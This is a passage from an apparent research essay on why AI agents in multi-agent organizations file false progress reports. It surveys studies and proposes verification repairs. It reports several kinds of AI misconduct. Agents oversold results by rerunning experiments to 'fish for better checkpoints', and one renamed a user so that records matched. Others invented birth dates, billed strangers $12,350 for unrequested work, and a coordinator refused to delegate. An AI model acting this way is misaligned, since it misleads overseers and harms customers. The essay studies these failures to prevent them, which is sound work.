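Ma and colleagues also checked the intermediate documents, and their counts fill in a step missing from the theory. The first summary misstated how firm or tentative the information was in 94% of cases, but misstated the decision itself in only 2%. In the next document, the customer database, the decision was wrong in 29% of cases. The caveats were lost first, with little immediate harm. An agent then had to enter a status in the database, and a tentative report such as "one manager likes the idea" does not fit easily into a status field.

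Later steps in the workflow caught 60 of 96 errors of this kind before they reached the customer. All 150 runs used several roles, so they don't show whether a single agent would have made fewer mistakes.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that an organization can affect what its agents record. Agents reviewed an incident with an internal cause after someone had blamed an outside vendor. When an intern made the accusation, the official report blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs. When a vice president with power over the reviewer made it, the figure was 20%, and reviewers opened fewer evidence records. The claim was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the accuser's position.

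In a follow-up with 48 runs, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, though with so few runs this could be chance (p = 0.07). A grander title without extra power did not raise the error rate. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor when the powerful vice president did, so the organization's influence depended on which model was used.

### Summaries of summaries

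Unlike these experiments, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) isolates the claim that each agent inherits a compressed version and makes it worse. It used 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. An agent could win a game after reading a 300-character statement of its rules, but almost never won without any knowledge of them. Liu then compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters, which its predecessor had written from the previous note and its own round.

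All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, eight agents in sequence ended up where one agent had been after about four rounds. Two further arrangements show where the knowledge went. These are the scores, out of five, of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most:

| Arrangement | Mean score in rounds 5–8 |
|---|---|
| One agent plays every round and keeps its full history | 4.24 |
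| A new agent each round, with the full record of earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| A new agent each round, with a short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A new agent each round, with a short note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss. Summarizing once lost about 0.8 points, and summarizing the summaries lost another 1.8. Asking the writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference, but giving them the original record recovered most of the loss.

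This supports the idea that inherited summaries do damage, but it points to the notes rather than the organization as the cause. A single agent that repeatedly condenses its own memory, as those in the AI Village do, should have the same problem. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six models, lost 19% of what it could have learned, compared with 30% to 48% for the four weakest, and its losses came from harder games.

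Repeated summarizing seems to cause omissions more than errors. Late in the chain, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had about half of the rules right and only 6% wrong, and the rest were missing. When a false rule got in, it reappeared in the next note 60% of the time and was corrected 16% of the time. But nobody in these games asked the players how the project was going. If a company demands an update, its agents may make up an answer where Liu's players left a gap.

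### The same model alone and in a group

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a group of agents built on the same model. It measured whether the work followed ethical guidelines, not whether reports were true. The results still bear on false reports, because when one agent hands part of a job to another, a warning that a test never took place can get lost in the same way as an instruction to avoid harm.

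Shen and colleagues used 12 tasks, ten of which they based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalized. In those ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. Its agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final text. In one task, modelled on a $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending, a bank wants 25% more profit from its loans and observes that poorer households bring in the most revenue. In the published examples, an agent working alone refused to target these households and suggested fairer products. A group of agents recommended looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

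For the other two tasks, a manager agent and several coding agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles. Its business score rose with views, and its ethics score fell with misinformation. The other program chose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had to balance costs against missed cases. The scores for both programs came directly from running them. For the proposals, AI graders judged business value and compared the content with the constitution, Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models.

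The table shows how far the groups' scores were above or below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude:

| Tasks | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

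With Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, and a refusal earns full marks for ethics, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the ethics gap. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, and 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal.

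Human raters also scored single agents higher than groups. They rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them, and gave single agents an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38. The AI graders' averages were 0.85 and 0.42. The human raters were not ethicists and only one person rated each proposal, but their agreement with the AI graders makes it unlikely that the gap is just a quirk of those graders.

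Shen and colleagues identified two mechanisms in the transcripts. One is that constraints get lost in delegation. Each worker thinks about its own part, and anything the manager agent leaves out of the instructions tends to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that handled financial projections or web searches contributed without considering them. The other is that objections have no effect. Agents in the consultancy ignored colleagues who raised concerns, then left them out of later emails. In the software team, one agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced version, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

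One run of the news task did produce a false record. The project's README, the file that explains a program to its users, listed "minimize spread of misinformation" as a goal, with a target of less than 20%. A different agent had written the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. The program recommended 50 articles, and 88% of them were misinformation. When a single agent did the whole task, the figure was 20%.

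The agent that wrote the README may have described the project's goal in good faith. The ranking code may also have been a misunderstanding, because a list with the worst articles first would make sense for a moderator. Shen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to neither agent having seen the other's work. But the agents shared a codebase, so either could have opened the other's file. As at Helios, the information was available, but no agent was assigned to compare the two.

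Two further results limit how much we can blame on the organization. Shen and colleagues built 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and the gap did not depend strongly on any of these. The choice of model mattered much more. Gaps were about as large with Sonnet 4, another Claude model, as with Opus 4.1. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size for news recommendations.

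OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap between agents working alone and in groups. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings. GPT-5-Mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its groups could barely function. Graded against OpenAI's published guidelines, these models showed differences in only some tasks. Changing the model made the problem disappear, which suggests that dividing work among agents isn't enough to cause it. The news task is the exception, where a better model didn't help.

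### McEntire's coding teams

McEntire tested his theory by arranging agents like companies to see whether they would develop the same faults without people. *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (McEntire, 2026) reports the results, and he describes the design in the interview. He gave four arrangements the same model, a $50 budget and the same job of building a software backend with seven services. He fixed the scoring rules in advance.

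| Arrangement | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent did everything | 100% |
| Hierarchy | A coordinator was to divide the work among others | 64% |
| Self-organizing group | Eight agents coordinated through shared files | 32% |
| Gated pipeline | Specialists worked in sequence, with reviews between stages | 0% |

GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports these figures as shares of 28 programming tasks, but McEntire describes one project scored out of 28, so the percentages correspond to 28, 18, 9 and 0 points. The comparison therefore comes from one author's test of one project, and he mentions no repeat runs in the interview. With so little data, an unlucky start could explain much of the difference between two arrangements.

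McEntire's accounts also disagree about the pipeline. He writes in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* that it spent its entire $50 on planning. In the interview, he says it spent $1.90 on five stages of planning and then stalled before writing any code. The pipeline delivers no product in either account, but stalling after $1.90 is a different problem from planning until the money runs out.

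Another reason the hierarchy's result is hard to interpret is that its coordinator, according to McEntire, refused to delegate because it judged that dividing the work would create risks where the parts had to fit together. If it kept most of the work to itself, the 64% is largely the score of one agent with a manager's prompt, and is weak evidence about hierarchies.

Using a model of information loss, McEntire calculates that the hierarchy retained 26% of the original specification's intent, while the single agent retained 86%. He calibrated the model on his experimental data, so these figures are more a restatement of the result than a test of the theory.

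The scores measure finished work, so a low score doesn't mean that a team reported its progress falsely. The closest thing to a false progress report is what McEntire calls "verification theater", in which nine verification stages in a pipeline reported "tests passed: zero out of zero". The statement was true, but a manager agent that looked only for the word "passed" could have concluded that the software had been tested. These stages presumably come from one of his two other studies, since the pipeline in the table never got beyond planning.

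McEntire's self-organizing group failed because its services didn't fit together. Carlini's compiler team coordinated in the same way, but had automatic tests to check its work. McEntire advises using as few agents as possible and replacing reviewers' opinions with tests written before the work begins.

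## The view that the models are at fault and better ones will report truthfully

Agents that work alone also misreport what they have done, and this is the main argument for blaming the models. In an experiment from September 2026, an agent running a business by itself billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. In another, from October, agents doing machine-learning research reran experiments so that chance could improve their results, and barely mentioned this in their write-ups. These agents had not been asked for good news by a manager or misled by a colleague's summary. On this view, an organization only passes on a fault that its members already have, and better models will remove that fault. This view fits Shen and colleagues' finding that the ethics gap between groups and single agents nearly closed with Opus 4.5 in two of three settings.

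"Better" can mean two things here, though. How often an agent falsely reports a task as finished depends on how often it fails and on what it says after failing:

share of tasks with a false completion report = share of tasks failed × share of failures reported as successes

Suppose an agent fails 60% of its tasks and reports half of those failures as successes, so it files false reports on 30% of its tasks. If its successor fails only 20% and still misreports half of its failures, the figure drops to 10%. But each failure is as likely to be misreported as before, and colleagues who have grown used to success may check less.

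The first factor is skill and the second is truthfulness. Most tests of agents measure only skill. Smyth and colleagues measured truthfulness when they counted how many incomplete reviews were presented as complete.

### Why training may reward a claim of success

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that a well-trained model will still make certain mistakes even if every statement in the collection is true. The proof compares writing with the simpler job of sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones:

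err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are wrong, and err_iiv is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and invalid statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the last two terms are small, and err is at least about twice err_iiv. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

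In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model and want it to score well on standard tests. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model writes a software fix that has to pass a set of tests.

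"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 50% sure would lose four points on average by answering (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9), so it does better to say that it doesn't know, which scores zero.

This explains invented birthdays better than invented progress, because the paper deals with factual questions, whereas an agent's false report often contradicts a log in its own context. On SWE-bench, for example, the tests score only the code, so an agent that writes "all fixed" above a broken patch gets zero, just like one that admits it failed. The scoring encourages the agent to submit something, but it doesn't reward the false claim.

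Only a grader that reads the agent's message can reward the claim itself. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one such grader, called a reward model. Developers often train this separate program to predict which answers human raters will like, then use it to score the language model. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns the same preference. A rater who can't see the system state will probably prefer "Done, all tests pass" to "I couldn't get this to work," but this is an inference, since neither paper measured reports of work.

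*PhantomBench* (2026) also links made-up answers to training that discourages models from admitting ignorance, but it cites Kalai and colleagues for this, so it provides little independent support. It adds that models fabricate more about concepts that are rare in their training data. Facts about what happened at a particular start-up last Friday are extremely rare, though an agent, unlike a model answering from memory, can often look them up. Kalai and colleagues note that looking things up does not fully solve the problem, because the grading still favors a guess when the search finds nothing.

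### TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early test of agents as office workers, reported both low scores and an odd kind of cheating. It simulated a small software company with its own chat service, file storage, code repository and project planner, and included 175 tasks in areas such as engineering, finance and human resources. The agent could message simulated colleagues, each with a name and a job, whose replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each task was divided into checkpoints, and a program usually inspected the system state to decide whether the agent had passed them, so the agent's own account of its work had little effect on its score.

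Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the 2025 update of the results, completed 30.3% of the tasks. It scored 39.3% with partial credit, which gives half the marks for checkpoints and the other half only for finishing the whole task. An agent that passes three of four equal checkpoints on a task gets 37.5%.

Xu and colleagues also tested the older model GPT-4o as a single agent, which completed 8.6% of the tasks, and as a system of several agents, which completed 4.0%. In the multi-agent system, the main agent handed web browsing to a helper, which often ran out of steps and then failed to resume where it had stopped. Defenders of the organizational view could cite this result, though the number of agents may not explain the gap, because the two systems also read web pages differently.

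In one task, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to question on the company chat, so it renamed another user to that person's name. In a different task, an agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and treated the job as finished without contacting that person. Stopping early could be plain incompetence, but the renaming is harder to excuse because it changed the system so that the records would appear to match the instructions. A check that looked only for a message to a user with the right name might have accepted it. Xu and colleagues give the renaming as an example and don't say how often such things happened.

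The models tested in TheAgentCompany are now old. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds a newer test on the same simulated company, with a much larger set of tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) is a closer guide to current office skills. It tested models on tasks from its authors' own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they apply to people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a colleague's earlier attempt, the AI had failed every task. The 65% isn't comparable with TheAgentCompany's figures because the tasks and marking are different. Both sets of figures measure skill, not the share of failures that the agents would have reported as successes.

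### Vending machines and real shops

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to manage for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and moves stock. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The simulation ends if the agent can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

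In late 2025 the best model finished the year with about $5,500. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, and Andon Labs' trend line for leading models rose by $822 a month. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's average.

A year of simulated trading takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so an agent that lost track of its stock or believed its own mistakes would probably do badly. A high balance therefore suggests that the agent keeps accurate notes for itself, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent tells others the truth. Under Andon Labs' instructions, only the bank balance counts, so an agent that won a discount by inventing a rival supplier's offer would score higher for it. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary by a software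 vendor, lists lying and collusion among the behaviors that emerged in Andon Labs' deployments, but doesn't report how common they were.

The real shops have done less well than the simulated one. By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI firms and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. In spring 2026 the company handed an agent a café in Stockholm. After about two weeks of trading, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but ZenML reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it. Both can be true, because a busy café can still lose money. The company's San Francisco store seems to have done no better. The title of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's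 AI-run Store* (2026) continues "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

An agent can run a shop badly and still describe it accurately, so these losses are not evidence of false reporting. A truthful report is also more useful to the owner of a shop that is doing badly than to the owner of a thriving one.

### Fifteen real businesses

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published a harder test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models thought up their own businesses and competed to make the most profit from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting. The agents could start subagents but could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. After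 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Conduct that bears on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | Refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | Twice entered made-up birth dates, and promised customers things it did not have |

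Astra ranked first by profit, although it sold nothing. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Fable made nearly all the sales, including building-permit reports and same-day funeral programs, but lost more than twice as much as Astra because it advertised heavily.

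Faisal mentions no agent that lied about its sales or claimed to have finished a job it had not done. Such a claim wouldn't have affected the ranking much, since the businesses had real bank accounts. The falsehoods on record were told to outsiders. Neon gave false birth dates to websites and made false promises to customers. Fable called a made-up birth date "a false statement about identity".

Neon was also the most independent of the three, completing tasks that the others sent to a person. Some of that independence may have come from making things up. When a form requires a birth date that an agent doesn't have, the agent can invent one or stop and ask, and a grader who counts completed forms will score the invention higher. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for exam questions. The evidence here that it also affects office work is slight, with two false dates, five businesses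 per model and little more than three days of trading.

### Agents with no colleagues

Bottleneck Labs, which runs similar experiments, gave its agents fewer rules. In its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents on different models each received $300, a computer, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself.

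An agent on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up CodeProbe, a service that reviewed public software projects for a fee. It prepared a few free reports, emailed them to the projects' owners and kept emailing until its providers blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe sends its own email whenever a business issues an invoice. So it issued 50 invoices to strangers, ranging from $49 to $599 and totaling $12,350, for reviews that nobody had ordered and that it had not done. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and voided the invoices. An agent on Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale, billing people for $81.

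An invoice normally implies that the recipient owes money, but the Qwen agent seems to have treated its invoices as advertising. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report. The case differs from the invented user testing at HurumoAI because nothing in the published reasoning suggests that the agent believed, or told anyone, that it had done the paid reviews. But it shows that an agent can put a false claim into a company's financial records without influence from colleagues. The order to make as much money as possible, with no rules about how, must be part of the cause.

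Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier run that is closer to a false progress report. The company gave an agent named Saul a working iPhone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business within 24 hours. Saul couldn't post on the usual marketing sites or get its advertising accounts to work. As the deadline approached, it arranged for a testing service to supply 50 testers, hoping to raise the number of users, and gave them an incentive to buy the app. The service cost $99.50, exactly the amount by which Saul's funds fell over the day. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

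Ratliff's agent had told him about 200 users who did not exist. Saul tried to pay for real users, so that any later report of growth would match the figures in the system. Better skill makes paying for users easier, because opening an account, designing a campaign and finding a way to pay all take some competence.

Epoch AI's research test gives the best evidence about the reports themselves, because the researchers compared write-ups with transcripts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a training method that would match SDPO, a recent human-made method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

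Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed down training. Fable's didn't help at all. Both agents nevertheless reported better numbers than their methods had earned, in the same way:

1. An agent found that its method made little difference.
2. It ran nearly identical training runs again and again. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many looks better than a typical one.
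3. It reported the favorable scores. Fable mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention them.
4. It described its method at length as something new, with little acknowledgment of the existing work on which its own reasoning showed that it had drawn.

Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but were misleading because of what they left out, so a reader who checked each sentence against the logs might find nothing false. The agents' reasoning is more damaging, because both recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model).

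The AI Village's organizers had not noticed any agent writing down an intention to lie and then lying. Epoch's transcripts come closer to that, though Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. In any of these cases, Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't fit well, because it explains why a model guesses when it is unsure of an answer, and these agents had recognized that the extra runs were worthless as evidence. Owen and Bye also suggest reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to raise its score, and this describes the agents' behavior better.

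Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from part of SDPO. It searched for "SDPO" in the code it had been given, yet its write-up didn't mention the technique or any earlier work behind its method. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. The newer models were more skilled, with help from memory, but they still oversold their work. The test covered only one task and a handful of runs, so it can't show whether overselling had become rarer.

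### Guessing rates

One measurement separates truthfulness from skill, but it covers factual questions rather than work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models questions on many topics and looks only at those they don't answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This corresponds to the second factor in the formula for false completion reports, because more knowledge alone can't lower it.

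In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't know the answer to, although it knew more of the answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which is lower in the firm's main ranking, guessed on 55%. Two closely related models are weak evidence of a wider trend, but they count against the idea that models automatically become more truthful as they become more capable.

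Google's models are better evidence for the optimists' view. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes the new model's gains in Artificial Analysis' main ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. About a month later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place both in that ranking and on the factual questions, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The ranking includes those questions, so a developer can now improve a model's rank by making it guess less. This is part of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues wanted popular tests to create.

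How far this carries over to progress reports is unknown. A model that declines to guess a historical date may still report unfinished work as done, because admitting that it doesn't know something is different from admitting that it hasn't finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's best aligned and tells customers they can delegate to it with more confidence. But the same model left SDPO out of its write-up. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1 is more relevant because it directly concerns false completion reports, though it comes from a developer testing its own product. An outside group could repeat the test by giving successive models the same tasks and counting how many reports on failed tasks admit the failure.

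## The view that the cause is poor task design and missing checks

According to the third explanation of false progress reports, most occur because nobody has defined precisely what the finished task looks like or checked the report against the system state, and colleagues then build on whatever the agent wrote. In the simulated telecom job, for example, the agent declared its task done too early and the software accepted the claim, though one line of code could have compared the connection's speed with the required minimum.

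If this view is right, a company can fix the problem without better models or fewer agents. Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that human institutions don't need every member to be reliable, because their structure limits the damage one person can do, and that groups of agents should be organized the same way. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a working compiler with automatic tests checking their work. Failure-First's official figure stayed wrong until someone queried the database. The news project that Shen and colleagues studied had set a measurable limit on misinformation, but the finished program far exceeded it. On this view, the project could have kept the same agents in the same roles if one of them had measured the output and acted on the result.

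The view better explains why false reports persist than why agents make them. In the fictional booking company, the product agent might still have invented its eight user sessions, but a check on Monday would have caught them before anyone redesigned a page.

### The MAST catalogue of failures

The largest collection of evidence for this view is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from traces, full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. Human experts first read about 150 traces and derived categories from the failures they saw. They revised the definitions until three experts, labelling separately, reached an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used OpenAI's o1 model for the labelling. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time,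 an agreement of 0.77 on the same scale.

The result is based on 1,642 traces of programming, mathematics and general tasks from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. The newest of these came out in February 2025, so the figures come from models that are now almost two years old.

MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The table gives each group's share of all recorded failures and the kinds that matter most for false progress reports:

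| Group | Share | Kinds that bear on false reports |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Not recognizing when the task is finished (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Actions that don't match the stated reasoning (13.2%); withheld information (0.85%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%); missing or incomplete verification (8.2%); ending too early (6.2%) |

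MAST has no category specifically for false reports. It covers stopping too early and skipping tests, but an agent can do either without claiming to have finished the work or run the test. The verification group comes closest. In one of its examples, a chess program passed a superficial review but was unusable because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. A manager agent that received "review passed" would have had no reason to doubt it.

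Verification makes up less than a quarter of the failures, but this share may understate the support for the design view because it counts only failures of checking. A check might also have caught failures in the other groups. The tiny share for withheld information is harder to interpret, because a labeller can record an omission only after noticing that the agent had the information and that a colleague needed it. That share may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the organizational view, in which omissions cause most of the harm.

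The name "system design" also presupposes the cause of the failures in this group. They include disobeying the task specification and repeating steps, and a weak model could do either under a perfectly clear design. When Cemri and colleagues ran programming tasks in MetaGPT with two different models, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The framework was the same, so the model must account for much of the difference. But the framework also made a difference. With the same model, MetaGPT had fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups and more in verification.

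A common failure is also not necessarily harmful. Repeating steps is the most frequent failure in MAST, at 15.7%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents running on a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. For those agents, repetition may have been part of searching for an answer.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the agents in each system behind MAST shared one coordinator and one workspace. Three of MAST's failures don't arise when each agent has a private context: repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations. These make up about a fifth of the failures in the catalogue. The other failures may also occur in different proportions in a company like HurumoAI, where each agent had its own memory document.

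The labels are uncertain too. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, found that AI judges given the same answers and the same definitions could disagree about what had gone wrong. It also found that most failures were silent, meaning the run ended normally with a wrong result and no error message. Software that waits for an error would miss these failures, which is a better argument for external checks than any of MAST's percentages.

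### Problems that every organization has

The INSEAD working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* sorted the MAST catalogue into general problems of organizing. Its abstract doesn't list these problems, but Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014) had earlier described four such problems: dividing the task, allocating the parts, distributing rewards and providing information. Several of the recorded cases fit these four easily. At Helios, no agent had the job of correcting the company's records, which is a problem of allocation. The case of the customer who was told of an approved discount is a problem of information.

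If the working paper is right, designers of agent companies can anticipate failures by going through a list of known problems and asking how their system solves each one. A better model would not eliminate these problems, though it may make some of them easier to solve.

Workable solutions "remain to be discovered", according to the working paper. Copying a company's job titles and weekly meetings gives agents the problems of an organization but not necessarily the solutions. A human company can reward an employee who admits a delay and dismiss one who hides it, but an agent has no career to protect, so that remedy doesn't carry over in any simple way. Software can, however, record every command an agent runs and test every claim in every report, which would be slow, expensive and insulting with people.

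### Five repairs

The most basic repair is a definition of done that a program can test. For example, "improve the payment page" is too vague to test, but it could be restated as "a new user can pay in under two minutes." Such definitions can be hard to write. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on automated testing of agent systems, notes that instructions are usually scattered over prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files, so a program has no single specification to test against. The definition should therefore be written in one place before work starts, preferably by somebody other than the agent doing the work.

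A report should include, as evidence, a pointer that a program can follow to the original record. Text that only looks like evidence is not enough. In the AI Village, a check that looked only for the right file name would have passed the empty mailing list. The best evidence is a record that the reporting agent can read but not edit, such as a bank statement or a test server's log.

A company can also give each official record a single keeper. At Failure-First, any session could renew the "Last verified" date by typing it. If only a script that queries the database could write the figure and the date, agents could still misquote the figure, but they couldn't mark the wrong one as verified. The keeper doesn't have to be a program. In the Helios simulation, a lasting memo that every role could see was enough to prevent drift. Above all, the keeper should work from the source rather than from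 the previous version of the record.

Attaching a source to each claim makes mutual reinforcement easier to spot. In the booking company, the developer agent's two apparent sources would both have led back to the same message from Monday, which would have had no source. In the AI Village, the claim that Heifer had "validated" the benefits tool would have included a link to the charity's refusal.

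Finally, claims in memory can carry a mark that shows whether anyone has checked them. The mark has to be a separate field that survives summarizing, unlike the "synthetic" labels that o3 could lose, on Tekofsky's account. Only the checking program should be able to set it to "checked", and it should also store the date and the test, because a claim that was true when checked may later become false. Databases also need a status for unsettled matters, such as "discussed, not decided", which might have prevented some of the false discount approvals that Ma and colleagues found.

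*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three groups to three places for checks: the instructions an agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result. It warns that checking the parts can't replace checking the whole. In the news project, checking only the README or only whether the ranking code ran would have revealed no problem.

A company might not need many checks. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system are often of a limited number of kinds, which keep recurring. If so, a team could study its last few dozen failures and write tests for the most common kinds, though it would have to repeat this work whenever it changed the agents' roles or the model.

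### A report that can be tested

Suppose the manager agent in the booking company writes on Wednesday, "User testing finished, performance up 40%." The two claims are unrelated, and both are too vague to be false.

"Finished" needs a number of users and a version of the app. "Performance" might mean speed, sales or completed bookings. Even if it means speed, 40% is ambiguous. If the payment page used to open in 2.0 seconds, 40% less time would be 1.2 seconds, but a 40% higher speed would be about 1.4. The company could settle these points before the work begins and have a program fill in the last column:

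| Claim | What must be true | Where the program looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight users have tested version 12 | Eight recordings of at least ten minutes, each made after the release of version 12 and matching a booked session | The video service and the calendar, which the agents can't edit | No recordings, no bookings |
| The payment page opens in 40% less time than in version 11 | The median of 200 timed loads is 40% lower, on the same computer | A timing script that the program runs itself | 2.0 seconds before, 1.9 after |

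The corrected report reads: "User testing of version 12 has not started. The payment page opens in 5% less time than in version 11 (median of 200 loads each, measured Wednesday at 2 p.m.)." The developer agent can now see that it has no user findings to act on and that the speed has barely changed.

Much of the benefit comes from the third column. If the company rules that a session counts only when its recording is in a particular folder, an empty folder shows that no session counts. An empty folder could not have shown the Village that its mailing list didn't exist, because the list might have been somewhere else.

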